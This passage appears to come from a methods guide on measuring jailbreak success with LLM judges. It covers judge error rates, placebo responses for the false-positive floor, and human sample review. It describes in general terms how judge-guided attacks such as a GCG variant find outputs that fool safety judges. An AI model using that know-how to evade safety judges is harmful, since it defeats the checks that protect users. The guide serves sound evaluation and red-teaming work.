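Applying a judge's error rates from one model to another can even reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology exam questions with known answers. The judge assessed whether each response was correct, but the arithmetic is the same for harm. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

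| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ignored that difference, and dividing by a small TPR − FPR magnified the resulting error. Using separate rates for each model removed the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from human labels for each model's answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the estimate. It ranked the two models correctly but overestimated the gap between them, and its interval excluded the true value.

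### What happens to a difference

Subtracting the unattacked baseline removes the judge's floor if the judge makes the same errors with and without the attack. The term FPR appears in both measured rates and cancels, leaving

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for two models scored by one judge. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 16. If the judge has a TPR of 100%, a constant FPR does not change the normalised advantage, because it multiplies both P − G and 1 − G by 1 − FPR, which cancels in the ratio.

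The best judge for measuring the difference between models may therefore be a poor one for estimating how often a model commits violations. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 were real violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other responses, so it reported a violation rate of 19.6%. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%, for a rate of 11.6%, which is much closer to the true 8.3%. But the first judge would preserve 61% of a true difference between models, compared with 49% for the second. Collot and colleagues recommend the first for comparing models.

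If the judge's error rates differ between the two conditions, the measured gap is biased. Suppose a system never gives an unsafe response, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its plain refusals but 10% of its odd-looking replies to a jailbreak. The measured gap is 8 points, slightly more than the 7.57 that MLCommons found overall. The bias can also go the other way. If 20% of responses are unsafe in both conditions, and a judge with no false positives catches 90% of them in plain text but only half when they are encoded, the attack will appear to make the system 8 points safer.

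Maple and colleagues warn that their judge's errors may vary with the attack, hazard, system and condition, and so may not cancel. The judge's false positive rate is at most about 11% on plain requests, so if it is near 19% under attack, it is higher there. The true gap would then be smaller than the measured one, unless the judge also misses many more unsafe responses under attack.

### Scoring placebo responses

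A tester can measure the floor directly by giving the judge placebos, responses known to be failures. The share that the judge flags is its FPR for that kind of response. Useful placebos include

- nonsense text,
- a fluent answer to an unrelated, harmless request,
- the harmful request translated or restated, with no answer, and
- a refusal written in the format that the attack demands, such as a role-play scene or a data table.

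The simplest placebo is a blank answer. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), named after the signal a light detector gives in the dark, tests judges that choose the better of two answers. The two answers are empty, contain only spaces or are identical, so any preference is an error. One judge's result reversed when the researchers separated these cases instead of pooling them, so testers should report each kind of placebo separately. Passing the blank test is weak evidence that a judge will reject fluent but useless text, such as Vicuna's responses to the translation attack.

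Placebos can also show whether extra material helps a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that looked for errors in answers, sometimes with the source document to check them against. With the wrong document as a placebo, the judge found 76% of the errors, up from 61% with no document, but its false positives rose by 69%. It was flagging more text, and some of the extra flags happened to mark real errors. With the correct document, it found 92% of the errors and produced fewer false positives than with no document.

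The floor can change with what the judge is shown, even for the same response. In a question-answering test from the same work, a judge without the source wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when given the question and 20% when given only the answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found fewer false positives when the judge wasn't given the question, particularly in mathematics. A jailbreak judge usually needs the request to tell whether the response answers it, so the placebo test should include the request too.

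For an attack with K tries, the tester should run K placebos per request through the whole procedure, including the step that selects the most promising response. The placebos' success rate is the baseline G, and (P − G)/(1 − G) corrects the measured success rate P for it. If the placebos resemble the attack's real failures, the corrected rate for single responses is α × (TPR − FPR)/(1 − FPR). This is at most the true success rate α, so the estimate is cautious. If the judge flags none of 300 independent placebos, its FPR on such text is below 1% with 95% confidence.

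That resemblance no longer holds when an attack uses a judge's scores to guide its search, because the search may find the responses most likely to fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes one such attack, a version of GCG. When it was used on Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that a different judge, JailJudge, ranked a harmful response above a harmless one was 0.48, no better than guessing. For ordinary GCG, it was 0.64. Ordinary placebos would probably set the floor too low for an attack guided by a judge. Using a different judge for the final score helps, but judges can share weaknesses. On several kinds of request, almost all the judges in that paper gave the same wrong answer.

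### Reviewing a random sample

Placebos don't show how many real successes the judge misses. To estimate that, people have to label a random sample of the test responses, including ones the judge marked safe. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only flagged responses, so they give the judge's precision but not its TPR or FPR.

Researchers often report only the rate at which the judge agrees with reviewers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two authors reviewed a random sample of 235 responses for factual errors, and the judge agreed with them 90.2% and 86.0% of the time. Those are good results for a test where errors are common, but when successes are rare, a judge with 90% agreement can still produce a large error in the measured ASR. If 5% of responses are harmful and the judge flags all of them plus 10.5% of the rest, it agrees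 with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time but reports an ASR of 15%, three times the true rate.

Recent judges can do better on narrow questions. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether responses contained each of ten required elements, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. Nearly all the errors credited an element that was missing. They also clustered by question, so an error rate estimated from many responses to a few questions would seem more precise than it is. However, these were ordinary responses, not the strange text that jailbreaks can produce.

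When successes are rare, the number of labels needed depends mostly on the FPR. Suppose α is 10%, TPR is 85% and FPR is 5%, so the judge marks 13% of responses as successes. If the tester labels 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of about ±5 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of responses scored by the judge. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the FPR. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing up the labels, which in this case gives about four harmless responses for every harmful one.

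Human labels contain errors too. Nine people independently labelled 40 of the MLCommons responses. They agreed closely on the final verdict (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less on whether a response treated the harmful act as acceptable (0.54) and how much practical help it gave (0.63). Only one person labelled each of the remaining responses, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors by the human reviewer.
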